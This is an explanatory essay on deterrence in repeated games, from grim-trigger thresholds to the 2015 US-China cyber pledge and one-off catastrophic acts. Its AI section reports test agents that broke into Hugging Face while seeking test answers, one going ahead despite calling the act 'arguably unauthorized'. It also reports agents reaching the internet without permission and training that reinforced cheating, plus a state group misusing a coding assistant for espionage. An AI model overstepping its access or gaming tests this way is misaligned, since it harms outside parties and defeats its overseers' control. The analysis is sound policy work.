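# Deterrence by Later Punishment: Repeated Small Violations and Single Decisive Acts

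## How a later penalty can restrain conduct now

Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what the actor expects to follow from it. A government that fears retaliation may leave its neighbour alone, and a firm that fears a fine may keep to the terms of its licence. Political scientists study deterrence mainly in connection with war and nuclear weapons, while lawyers and economists study it in connection with crime, cartels and broken contracts. Game theorists have given all of them the same way to weigh a present gain against a later penalty. Parties who expect to deal with each other again have something to lose, and a threat to take it away can outweigh what they would gain by cheating now.

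That arithmetic applies to some violations much better than others. A violation is any breach of a rule or agreement (game theorists call it a defection). A small violation brings a modest gain and leaves the other parties able to respond. A decisive act is a single violation after which punishment is impossible or cannot outweigh what the violator has gained. Anyone who wants to protect an agreement against both must determine whether it is enough that potential violators expect others to identify and punish them afterwards, or whether someone still needs to stop the act while it is happening.

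### Punishing an act and blocking it

Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty afterward, as when a shop hands its camera footage to the police. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, as when a shop keeps its stock in locked cabinets. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, counts both among the classic mechanisms and borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's list of what any deterrent threat requires. The other side has to hear the threat, believe it, and value what the penalty would harm. It also has to trust that it will escape the penalty if it complies, since an actor who expects punishment either way loses nothing by misbehaving.

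*Beyond deterrence* (2023) points out that the power to deny affects an attacker's calculations before an attack begins and helps a state fend off the attack itself. The threat of punishment affects only the calculations. If the threat fails, carrying it out hurts the violator and may discourage the next one, but the act has already happened. Punishment therefore has very little value against an actor who is reckless, misinformed or indifferent to the penalty, while denial can still help fend off the attack.

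Punishment also requires more information than physical prevention does, because the violator must be identified. A lock works even against an unknown thief. Detection means noticing that a violation has happened, and attribution means establishing who carried it out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes the two when discussing rules on large-scale AI computing. An inspector may have good evidence of a forbidden computation and still not know whether to blame the cloud company that owns the machines or the customer who rented them, or whether a company that broke the rules had its government's backing. One remedy in the paper is to require cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they would probably notice them sooner than an international inspector would.

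Lawfare's *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* explains that, under the international law of state responsibility, the victim of a wrongful act may take countermeasures only against the state responsible, which implies that the victim must first identify that state. The law does not specify whether milder responses require the same groundwork. Attackers know that victims need to identify them, and they sometimes imitate one another. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, the security executive Joe Saunders argues that AI makes such imitation easier, though he offers no figures.

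Correctly identifying who committed a violation does not by itself penalize them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats verification (checking whether the parties comply) and enforcement (responding to a violation) as separate components of an agreement.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once

The usual model of a tempting violation is the prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Oye tells the standard story in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. The police hold two suspects in a serious crime but can prove only a lesser one. If both keep quiet, both get short sentences. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a very long sentence. If both inform, both get sentences of intermediate length. Each suspect does better by informing, whatever the other does. If both reason this way, they both inform and serve longer than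 if they had both kept quiet.

Two parties to an agreement, A and B, can take the place of the suspects, with each choosing whether to comply. *Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the following payoffs, where higher is better and A's payoff comes first.

| | B complies | B violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A violates | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A earns 3 by complying and 5 by violating. If B violates, A earns 0 by complying and 1 by violating. A earns more by violating in either case, and the same holds for B, so both violate and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had complied. Mutual violation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party can do better by changing only its own choice. B cannot deter A by threatening to retaliate later, because the game has only one round.

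### Adding a future

Suppose A and B play the same game every period, with no fixed last period, and each can see the other's past moves. Either can then adopt a trigger strategy, which means complying until the other side violates and then punishing. The harshest version is grim trigger, under which a single violation ends compliance for good. Tit for tat is milder. The player complies in the first period and then copies the other side's last move, so the punishment stops when the other side returns to compliance. Grim trigger is easier to calculate with.

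Game theorists compare payoffs at different dates with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it arrives next period and 0.81 if it arrives the period after. Lecture slides from MIT list impatience, inflation, death, and the possibility that the game will change as reasons for discounting. Oye gives the example of leaders in their final term, who probably discount the future more heavily than leaders who expect to win re-election.

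Write c for the payoff from mutual compliance (3), d for the payoff from violating against a partner who complies (5), and p for the payoff during punishment (1). If B plays grim trigger and A complies for ever, A's total is

c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ).

If A violates now, it collects d once. From then on B violates in every period, and the best A can do in reply is to violate as well, for p each time. The total is

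d + δp + δ²p + … = d + δp/(1 − δ).

Compliance is at least as good when c/(1 − δ) ≥ d + δp/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives c ≥ (1 − δ)d + δp, and collecting the terms in δ gives

**δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).**

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. Jackson and colleagues explain that this means a player has to care about tomorrow at least half as much as about today.

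| δ | A's total if it complies for ever | A's total if it violates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 4.29 | 5.43 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 7.33 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The violation earns A an extra 2 in every row, but the weight of the later loss, which is 2 in each period, changes from row to row. The loss carries little weight for an actor who is impatient or who doubts that the relationship will last. A government that would weigh next year at 0.9 if next year were certain, but sees only an even chance of further dealings, has an effective δ of 0.45, which is too low for the threat to deter it.

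B might not carry out the punishment, because doing so would also lower B's own payoff from 3 to 1. The threat is still credible in the game theorist's sense, because mutual violation is an equilibrium of the single round. If each side expects the other to violate, neither gains by returning to compliance alone. But this credibility is fairly weak, because both sides would gain by returning to compliance together, and a violator who expects B to forgive after a while will not believe that the punishment will last for ever.

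The formula also shows how to strengthen a threat without making anyone more patient. Oye discusses issue linkage, in which a state answers a violation in one field with retaliation in another. Suppose A and B also have trade worth 2 a period to each, which B will end after a violation. A now earns 5 a period by complying, 7 once by violating, and still 1 a period under punishment. The required δ falls from one half to one third.

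The derivation tested only one plan of misconduct, in which A violates now and then does whatever the strategy prescribes. A could plan something more elaborate, such as violating, complying for two periods and violating again. Game theorists use the one-shot deviation principle to rule out all such plans at once. It says that if no player can gain by departing from a strategy once and then returning to it, whatever has happened before, then no player can gain from a longer series of departures either.

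*Repeated Games*, a London School of Economics lecture handout, explains the reasoning behind the one-shot deviation principle. If a finite series of departures from a plan is profitable, either the last departure is profitable on its own or the player can drop it and still gain from the rest. Repeating this step eventually leaves a single profitable departure. For an endless series, the argument also uses discounting to ignore the distant future and assumes that the best payoff in any one period is finite. The principle is a method for checking equilibria, and "one-shot" refers to a single departure from the plan, not to a catastrophic single act.

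### What the folk theorem claims

The general result behind the example is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a strong version. A player's floor is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. For any feasible division of payoffs that gives each of two players more than its floor, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game produces that division if the players are patient enough. The result extends to larger groups under an added condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out punishments. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that the strategies remain best replies after every possible history, including those in which someone is due for punishment.

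In the game between A and B, the floor is 1, because the worst B can do to A is violate, and A can always secure 1 by violating in return. Sadler notes in *Repeated Games* that, in general, a player can never receive less than the floor in any period. Grim trigger therefore already imposes the heaviest penalty the game allows, so no other threat could sustain compliance in every period when δ is below 0.5.

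The theorem establishes that compliance is possible, but not that patient parties will comply. Mutual violation in every period remains an equilibrium at any δ, however close to 1, because a party that expects the other to violate for ever has no reason to comply. In another equilibrium, A and B take turns violating while the other complies, and both return to permanent violation if either breaks the pattern. At δ = 0.9, this arrangement is worth about 26 to whoever violates first and about 24 to the other, compared with 30 each from steady compliance and 10 each from steady violation. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the parties will reach, so a forecast that two particular governments will keep an agreement needs evidence about what each expects of the other, as well as evidence that they are patient.

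The theorem in this form also holds only for games without a known end. If A and B both know that period 100 is the last, neither has anything to lose by violating then. Both foresee this, so compliance in period 99 can earn no reward, and the same reasoning rules out compliance in every earlier period. Oye thinks the objection matters little between states, because governments generally do not know when the last round will come. Fudenberg and Maskin add that people do seem to cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation, which they credit to Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts, is that players are unsure of each other's motives. Even a small chance that an opponent would carry out a threat at a loss to itself then gives every player a reputation worth keeping.

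A threat can deter a violation only if the violator will still have something to lose afterwards. The LSE handout gives an example with only two periods. In the first, mutual compliance gives each player 5, and a violation gives the violator 6. The second period has a good equilibrium worth 4 to each player and a bad one worth 1, and the players settle on the good one only if both complied before. If δ is the weight a player puts on the second period, compliance is worth 5 + 4δ and violation is worth 6 + δ, so the threat works when δ is at least one third.

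### What the calculation takes for granted

The derivation depends on four assumptions: the game continues, others can identify the violator, the punisher keeps the means and the will to punish, and the gain from any one violation is bounded.

For a game to continue, both parties must survive, and each round must leave the next round's options and payoffs much the same. Oye regards the second condition as quite restrictive. Changes in military budgets usually meet it, since this year's spending leaves next year's options fairly stable. A surprise attack does not meet it where attackers have the advantage over defenders, because the attack changes the options and payoffs of every later round. A state considering such an attack is therefore in something close to a single-play game, even if it has dealt with its rival for decades.

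The LSE handout assumes that players observe past actions perfectly. Real parties may not even agree on what counts as a violation. According to Oye, the United States and the Soviet Union held markedly different views of what would breach the terms of détente. Late or intermittent detection weakens the threat of punishment but does not necessarily destroy it. Having more players makes the problem worse, because a punishment that cannot single out the guilty party falls on everyone. Oye imagines a dilemma with twenty prisoners, in which any one confession can convict them all. A prisoner who responds to another's confession by confessing also punishes the eighteen who did nothing, and may set off a general collapse of cooperation.

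The model also assumes that B survives whatever A does and keeps its full power to retaliate. If a violation eliminates B, B cannot punish it. If B survives, it must still want to punish A. Fudenberg and Maskin stress that punishing must be in the punishers' own interest. For harsher punishments, this means the punishers must expect to be penalised themselves if they let a violator off. Domestic politics can also make punishment harder. Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in response to a rival's restraint. If a government cannot reward restraint, it has little to withhold when the rival stops showing it.

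*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a possible international agreement to restrain AI would require states to believe that violations will meet with consequences, in extreme cases military ones. The paper raises the concern that leaders may be unwilling to commit to this, but replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rule on others. This reply is persuasive when a forbidden project is still under way, because a worried leader has strong reason to halt it. It is weaker for a penalty imposed after the project has succeeded, when punishing requires sacrifices and what the leader feared has already happened.

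The last assumption concerns the size of the gain from violating. Jackson and colleagues rerun their example with the payoff from violating raised from 5 to 10 and all else unchanged, and the required δ rises from 1/2 to 7/9. With a payoff of 100, it would be about 0.98. For any given level of patience, then, the threat can deter only violations whose gain is below some limit. At δ = 0.9, losing 2 in every future period is equivalent to losing 18 today, so a violation that gains A more than 18 at once is worth committing even though the punishment is certain and never ends.

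Negotiators can sometimes keep the gain under the ceiling by dividing a large transaction into smaller ones. Oye gives the example of a sale of a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars, which is safer as a series of deliveries and payments than as a single exchange. He suggests the same approach for arms reductions and for troop withdrawals from disputed territory. The method works only if the parties can divide the transaction and agree on a schedule in advance, so it does not apply to a surprise attack.

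## When sanctions restrain repeated small violations

The threshold of one half assumes that punishment starts in the next period and follows every violation. Real sanctions rarely meet either condition. Investigators may need months to establish who broke into a network, and many intrusions are never attributed to anyone. Delayed and missed punishments both weaken a threat, though by less than one might expect. The size of the effect can be calculated from the payoffs used so far (3 for mutual compliance, 5 for violating against a partner who complies, 1 under punishment).

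### Late punishment

Suppose B starts to punish k periods after A's first violation, because B needs that long to find the violation and prove whose it was. Until then B goes on complying, so A can collect d in each of the k periods. After that A gets p. A's total is

d(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k p/(1 − δ).

Steady compliance is still worth c/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that compliance is at least as good when

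**δ^k ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).**

When k = 1, this is the earlier condition. The right-hand side is still 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.79 if punishment arrives after three periods and 0.94 if it arrives after twelve.

The term δ^k is the weight A gives today to a payoff k periods away. A therefore complies if it gives a weight of at least one half to payoffs on the date punishment begins. For example, a government with a yearly δ of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.53 to payoffs six years away and 0.48 to payoffs seven years away. Permanent sanctions would deter this government even if a long investigation of its hacking campaign delayed them until six years after its first violation, but not if they began a year later.

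Sanctions also tend to end, and delay makes a temporary sanction much less useful. If the parties comply again after the punishment, A gains 2 in each period before B responds and loses 2 in each period of punishment. Because the losses come later, they must last longer than the gains to deter A.

| Periods before punishment starts | Lowest δ at which permanent punishment deters | Periods of punishment needed at δ = 0.9 |
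| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 21 |
| 12 | 0.94 | no length is enough |

A prompt sanction can be short, but one delayed by six periods has to last more than three times as long as the delay, which few governments could convincingly promise.

### Violations that nobody traces

Now let punishment start promptly again, but suppose B can attribute each violation only with probability q. If B fails, play carries on as though nothing had happened. A single violation earns A an extra d − c at once. With probability q it also costs A the difference between compliance and punishment in every later period, which is worth δ(c − p)/(1 − δ) today. Compliance is at least as good when the expected loss covers the gain, which means

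**q ≥ (d − c)(1 − δ)/(δ(c − p)).**

At δ = 0.9 this comes to (2 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 2), or about 11%. B can fail to trace eight violations out of nine and still deter A, because A gains 2 from a violation and loses 18 if B traces it.

The one-shot deviation principle implies that A cannot do better by violating repeatedly until B catches it. At q = 1/9, violating until caught is worth exactly 30, the same as complying forever. B is also likely to catch a persistent violator fairly quickly. The chance that ten violations in a row all go untraced is 31%, and for twenty it is 9%.

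The required q depends heavily on δ and on the payoff from violating. At δ = 0.7 it is 43%, and at δ = 0.5 B has to trace every violation. Patchy attribution is enough to deter small violations because the violator gains little from each one. If the payoff rises from 5 to 10, the required q at δ = 0.9 rises from 11% to 39%, and at a payoff of 21 it reaches 100%.

Slowness and patchiness also make each other worse. Suppose B traces each violation with probability q but needs k periods to do it, and A keeps violating until punishment starts. The average weight A gives to the date of its first traceable violation is q/(1 − δ(1 − q)), and the condition for compliance becomes

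δ^k q/(1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

At δ = 0.9, a delay of three periods raises the required q from 11% to 18%. A delay of six raises it to 61%, and with a delay of seven, even certain attribution does not deter the violator. A more patient violator is much easier to deter. At δ = 0.99 and a delay of twelve periods, B needs to trace only slightly more than 1% of violations.

So far, B has never accused A wrongly. Suppose instead that B wrongly blames a compliant A in 2% of periods and then punishes it permanently. At δ = 0.9, the q needed for deterrence rises from 11% to about 15%, and the value of compliance to A falls from 30 to about 27. B could require stronger evidence before it punishes, but it would then miss more real violations.

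One way to restrain repeated small violations is to judge a record of conduct instead of a single act. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to choose their moves at random in fixed proportions, so that no single move proves a breach. Each player runs a statistical test on the other's accumulated moves and punishes only if the other fails it. Some of these tests keep the risk of a false alarm below a set limit however long the game lasts, and still detect, within a finite expected time, any violation that affects payoffs. Patient players can then sustain any division of payoffs that gives each player more than its floor. The result uses a looser definition of equilibrium than the folk theorem, one that lets players ignore very unlikely histories.

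Statistics help less when the evidence fits several suspects equally well. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) analyzes a prisoner's dilemma in which the players see only a public signal, which is either good or bad. A bad signal suggests that somebody violated but doesn't show who. Some cooperation can survive, though possibly less than if the violator could be identified, because any punishment has to fall on both players.

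### What people do in the laboratory

Economists test these predictions by having pairs of people play the prisoner's dilemma for money. After each round, a random draw with odds known to the players determines whether the pair plays another. A 90% chance of another round corresponds to δ = 0.9. When the game ends, participants usually start again with a new partner, so they can learn from experience.

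Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled the results of 15 papers in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018. The data cover 2,415 participants, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and odds of another round, including some one-round games for comparison. Dal Bó and Fréchette focus on the first round of each game because later choices depend on what the partner has already done. One or both of them co-wrote two-fifths of the papers, but they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

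The chance of another round affects cooperation (the economists' word for compliance) much more when players are experienced. In a 1978 experiment by Roth and Murnighan, participants played a single game against a programmed opponent, and cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% as the chance of another round went from about 10% to about 90%. Using newer data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that with similar payoffs, cooperation among players in their fifteenth game would rise from 20% to 81% over the same range. With the payoffs of A and B, their fitted equation gives a cooperation rate of about 10% when there is no second round, 43% at δ = 0.5 and 75% at δ = 0.9.

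The table shows the share of participants who complied in the first round. The middle column covers all the games in which compliance is an equilibrium. The last column covers only those in which compliance is also safe, in a sense explained below, for someone unsure what their partner will do.

| Game in the session | δ below the threshold | δ at or above the threshold | Compliance also safe under doubt |
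| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 34% | 51% | 54% |
| 7th | 14% | 49% | 56% |
| 15th | 17% | 53% | 63% |

The threshold is good at predicting where compliance will fail, but much worse at predicting where it will succeed. Below the threshold, people who begin by complying mostly give up, as Dal Bó and Fréchette had already found in a 2011 experiment of their own, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Above it, about half the participants still violate in the first round, even after a good deal of practice, which is consistent with the folk theorem.

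One problem with the threshold is that it leaves out the victim's payoff. In the game between A and B, a player who complies while the other violates gets 0, but the formula doesn't include this number. A player who doubts the other's intentions will care about it. One way to account for this doubt is to ask whether grim trigger does better than permanent violation when the partner is equally likely to be playing either. For A and B, this stricter test raises the threshold for δ to 0.6.

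By the same comparison, at δ = 0.55, A should comply only if it thinks there is at least a 69% chance that B is playing grim trigger. This threshold drops to 20% at δ = 0.75 and 6% at δ = 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high rates of cooperation only where the threshold is low. In an agreement between governments, a threat that barely satisfies the formula will therefore probably fail.

The experiments also give some evidence that people comply because of what may happen in later rounds. In one study that the survey describes, participants could choose one move for the last round and another for any earlier round, and they violated more often in the last. Altruism, gender and attitudes to risk show no robust link with cooperation in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium. Personal patience shows no robust link either, which is consistent with the theory because a game lasts only minutes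 and the experimenter sets the odds of its continuing.

Cooperation often survives when players get unreliable information about each other. In an experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, the report of a partner's move was wrong one time in ten. In the last games, 65% of participants with perfect information complied in the first round, compared with 73% of those whose unreliable reports were visible to both players and 61% of those who saw only their own reports. Players facing such errors also tend to punish differently, waiting for a second or third bad report before retaliating, or returning to compliance after a while.

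Sanctions can fail to restrain small violations when reports of them are too inaccurate. Matsushima and Toyama varied the accuracy of private reports and found that 78% of participants complied in the first round when reports were right 90% of the time, but only 44% did when reports were right 60% of the time. The lower figure is about what Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect from people playing a single round with those payoffs. Reports that are right 60% of the time are not much better than chance, so retaliation based on them falls on the innocent nearly as often as on the guilty.

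These games are played for small sums, neither player can put the other out of action, and the gain from a violation is the same every time. They therefore provide good evidence about small violations but none about decisive acts.

Software can also learn to punish. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten pairs of trading algorithms to sell identical holdings of an asset over ten steps. Every sale lowered the price for both sellers, so both did better if neither hurried. The algorithms could not communicate, but all ten pairs learned to sell more slowly than would be expected under competition. The researchers then made one algorithm sell at a rate that would have been profitable if the other had not reacted. The other began selling faster and pushed the price down, and in all ten pairs the deviator lost more than it had gained. The punisher's own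 average result barely changed. The test covered only one kind of deviation, in a market with almost no random price movement. The punishment also protected a form of collusion, which shows that punishment can sustain harmful agreements as well as good ones.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial cyber espionage

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for economic advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. The agreement is a fairly good test of the theory because commercial hacking consists of many separate intrusions, each with a limited gain, and the two governments expected to deal with each other for decades.

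The threat had built up over the previous two and a half years. In February 2013 a private report on a group known as APT1 attributed years of corporate theft to a named unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first charges against foreign government personnel for commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks, and by September newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use them against Chinese firms.

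Geopolitical Monitor interprets this history as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the United States played tit for tat. The indictments had little legal force because China and the United States have no extradition treaty, but they embarrassed the Chinese government and showed that the United States could name individuals. The sanctions threat came during a slowdown in the Chinese economy, when losing trade would have hurt more. In the formula, exposure raised q and the sanctions threat lowered p.

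Intrusions did fall. The American security company FireEye, which had bought Mandiant, the publisher of the APT1 report, at the end of 2013, tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 successful break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, including 182 in the United States. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the company recorded more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye's monthly figures include every break-in active that month, so a long one can be counted several times and the figures do not add up to 262. Reuters reported in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) that break-ins had dropped 90% in two years, and that some security executives and government advisers thought China was keeping its word.

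However, the timing does not fit the pledge well, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye noticed a further dip just before Xi's visit, possibly arranged to avoid bad publicity, but activity was already falling. The Diplomat (2016) took the same data to mean that the agreement itself had only a small effect.

An earlier start to the decline weakens the case for deterrence less than the case for the pledge. The first indictments came in May 2014, and the Chinese government, having just learned that its officers could be named and charged, had reason to cut back before it made any pledge. But in those months Xi was also centralising control over the army's hacking units and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own ends, which may well have included hacking on the side for local companies. FireEye attributes the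 decline to these reforms together with public exposure and American pressure. It does not estimate how much each contributed, and it could not have done so from these data, because all three came at about the same time.

Some of the activity probably moved elsewhere. A researcher at the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab told Reuters (2016) that spying on Russian agencies and technology firms had surged since late 2015, and that other targets were in India, Japan and South Korea. One group had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to governments in the former Soviet Union. Deterrence would produce this pattern if the threat came only from Washington, but so would a military decision to concentrate on neighbouring countries.

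A third possibility is that the hackers got better at hiding. FireEye could see only what its customers' networks and its own investigations revealed, and it described the remaining threat as "less voluminous but more focused". In an FCW interview, one of its analysts similarly cautioned that China was recalculating how to use cyber espionage and had not necessarily given it up. If the groups left fewer traces, recorded intrusions would have fallen partly because fewer were detected.

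It was also hard to tell which intrusions broke the pledge. One group had entered an American software company's network in 2012 and in 2014 packaged data on navigation projects, apparently to take it out. It returned in early 2016 and looked at files on one of those projects, but removed nothing. Armies and manufacturers both use navigation technology, so the victim could not know whether this was permitted spying or forbidden theft without knowing who would use the files. An American official deciding on sanctions had to establish the purpose of an intrusion as well as who was behind it, which lowered q for forbidden theft.

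The restraint, whatever caused it, did not last. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge, and that December the Justice Department charged two Chinese nationals over a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The United States also put tariffs on Chinese goods that year, citing intellectual-property theft as one reason. The tariffs may have weakened whatever deterrence remained, because a government that expects to be punished anyway has less reason to comply. They may equally have been a response to theft that had already resumed.

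After culprits were named and there was a believable threat to trade, one large security company saw fewer break-ins for several years. The episode does not establish that the threat caused the decline, and it gives no support to the idea that a signed promise is enough.

### AI incidents in 2025 and 2026

Two incidents involving AI systems show how long attribution now takes and what follows it. In mid-September 2025 the American developer Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and on 13 November it made the case public in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted about 30 organisations and automated 80–90% of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the organisations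 affected and informed the authorities.

Two months from discovery to a public accusation is quick by the delay formula's standard, and high confidence far exceeds the 11% needed to deter patient violators. But the penalty is weak, because a state-sponsored group that loses an account can open another or switch to a different company's model. If the penalty lowers the group's payoff by 0.2 a period, rather than the 2 assumed earlier, deterrence at δ = 0.9 would require a q of 111%, which is impossible. Anthropic could identify the violator and stop that particular campaign, but only a government could impose a loss large enough to discourage the next one.

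The second incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. AI agents running on these models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main steps of the intrusion to 10–12 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI on 19 July. Investigators connected this activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models were responsible.

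The victim therefore knew about the intrusion before the operator did, and the public learned whose agents were responsible within about ten days of the act. This attribution was very fast, but it depended on OpenAI investigating itself and coming forward.

OpenAI described consequences that it had imposed on itself. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model involved, restricted researchers' access to it, and asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the models had behaved. It accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls, and later reported that it had delayed its largest training runs. Deactivating the model also prevented it from repeating the act, which no fine can do.

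### Acts that nobody ordered

The espionage group chose to attack its targets and stood to gain from the intrusions, so it could have weighed that gain against a penalty, as A does in the model. But nobody at OpenAI decided to break into Hugging Face. The models were looking for answers to a test, and OpenAI said that they acted without malicious intent and that the intrusion did not raise their scores. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical review and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

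A later penalty on the company could not have changed what the agents did while they were running. In written reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but the intrusion went ahead. Any restraint an agent shows at such a moment has to come from its training or the controls around it, both of which people put in place beforehand.

A penalty can change how much care those people take. Suppose closer monitoring costs a developer 1 a month and cuts the monthly chance of an unordered intrusion from 10% to 4%. A developer that considers only its costs will pay for the monitoring if each intrusion costs it more than 1/0.06, or about 17. If outsiders trace only half of the intrusions, the penalty for each traced intrusion has to be about 33. Fines for AI developers work this way when the harm was an accident. They do not reduce the remaining 4% chance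 unless the developer can buy a further precaution.

OpenAI could have taken more care. In late May, six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know the extent of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also found that similar cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs and that the training had reinforced it. A developer that expected a heavy penalty for an intrusion would have had more reason to follow up on each of these signs.

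A developer that skimps on care makes that choice again every month. Each month without proper monitoring saves a little money, and an inspector who checks the developer's safeguards only occasionally may still find the gap in time to penalise it. The reasoning about repeated small violations therefore applies to the precautions, but not to the accident. The Chinese government may have been in a similar position in 2015. FireEye doubted that the state directed all 72 groups, which seemed to include contractors, criminals and patriotic volunteers, so keeping the pledge would have meant controlling people who sometimes acted without orders.

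Heavier penalties can discourage disclosure where attribution relies on the operator's honesty. OpenAI traced the July intrusion to its own models and announced it the next day. A developer that expected a ruinous fine would have more reason to keep quiet, which lowers q for everyone. Regulators can offset this by fining developers much less for accidents they report promptly than for those someone else uncovers, so that staying silent carries a higher expected fine than reporting.

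## What separates a small violation from a decisive one

The scale of an act is a poor guide to whether later punishment can deter it. Punishment can deter a fraud worth billions if a court can still seize the money and imprison the fraudster, but it may not deter ten minutes of sabotage that disables a country's early-warning radar just before an attack. Three other properties matter: the gain may exceed the largest penalty anyone can impose, the act may remove the punisher's ability or will to punish, and the harm may be impossible to stop or undo. An act can have any one of these properties without the others, and each defeats a different assumption behind the threat of punishment.

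### Gains, punishers and harms

If A gains more from a violation than the largest penalty B can impose, its later losses will never add up to more than it won. At δ = 0.9, the most B could take from A was worth 18 today. This ceiling rises to 198 if A is very patient, with δ = 0.99, and falls below 5 if δ = 0.7, so a gain of 20 may be decisive for one government and easy to deter in another. The ceiling also rises if B has more to withhold. If B can also end trade worth 2 a period to A, the ceiling at δ = 0.9 goes from 18 to 36.

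If a violation stops B from retaliating, A has nothing to lose later, so even a gain of 0.1 makes the violation worthwhile. B may be unable to punish A because A has destroyed its forces, or B may keep all its weapons but lose the will to use them. A government that has lost a remote island may still have enough ships to blockade the invader but decide that the island is not worth a war.

Either of these properties makes an act decisive, but uncontainable harm does so without changing the violator's calculation. A person who releases a contagious disease may gain nothing, be easy to identify and spend the rest of their life in prison, so the threat of prison may deter every rational person who considers it. But the threat will sometimes fail to deter people who are reckless, misinformed or indifferent to prison. Victims can absorb an occasional failure if the violation is small, but not if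 it causes a pandemic. B could miss eight small violations out of nine and still protect the agreement.

### When one failure is too many

Suppose a threat works so well that the chance of anyone committing the act is only 1% a year. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one failure is still about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). That risk would be very low for burglaries at a particular company but alarmingly high for engineered pandemics. Keeping the 50-year chance of an engineered pandemic below 5% would require a yearly chance of about 0.1%.

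More actors make the problem worse. If twenty laboratories each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing the disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is 63%.

These figures assume that the chance of failure is the same every year and that failures are independent. If the true yearly chance is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is still 1%, but the 50-year chance falls to 32%. A long quiet period would then be some evidence that the threat works, but fairly weak evidence, because 50 quiet years are more likely than not even when the yearly chance is 1%.

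The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends this reasoning to an extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

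Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of physics. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments might have banned nuclear physics or confiscated glass and batteries, but someone would have leaked or rediscovered the secret, and people would have hidden some of the materials. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, the authorities execute people on the spot for possessing banned materials, and attackers still destroy many cities.

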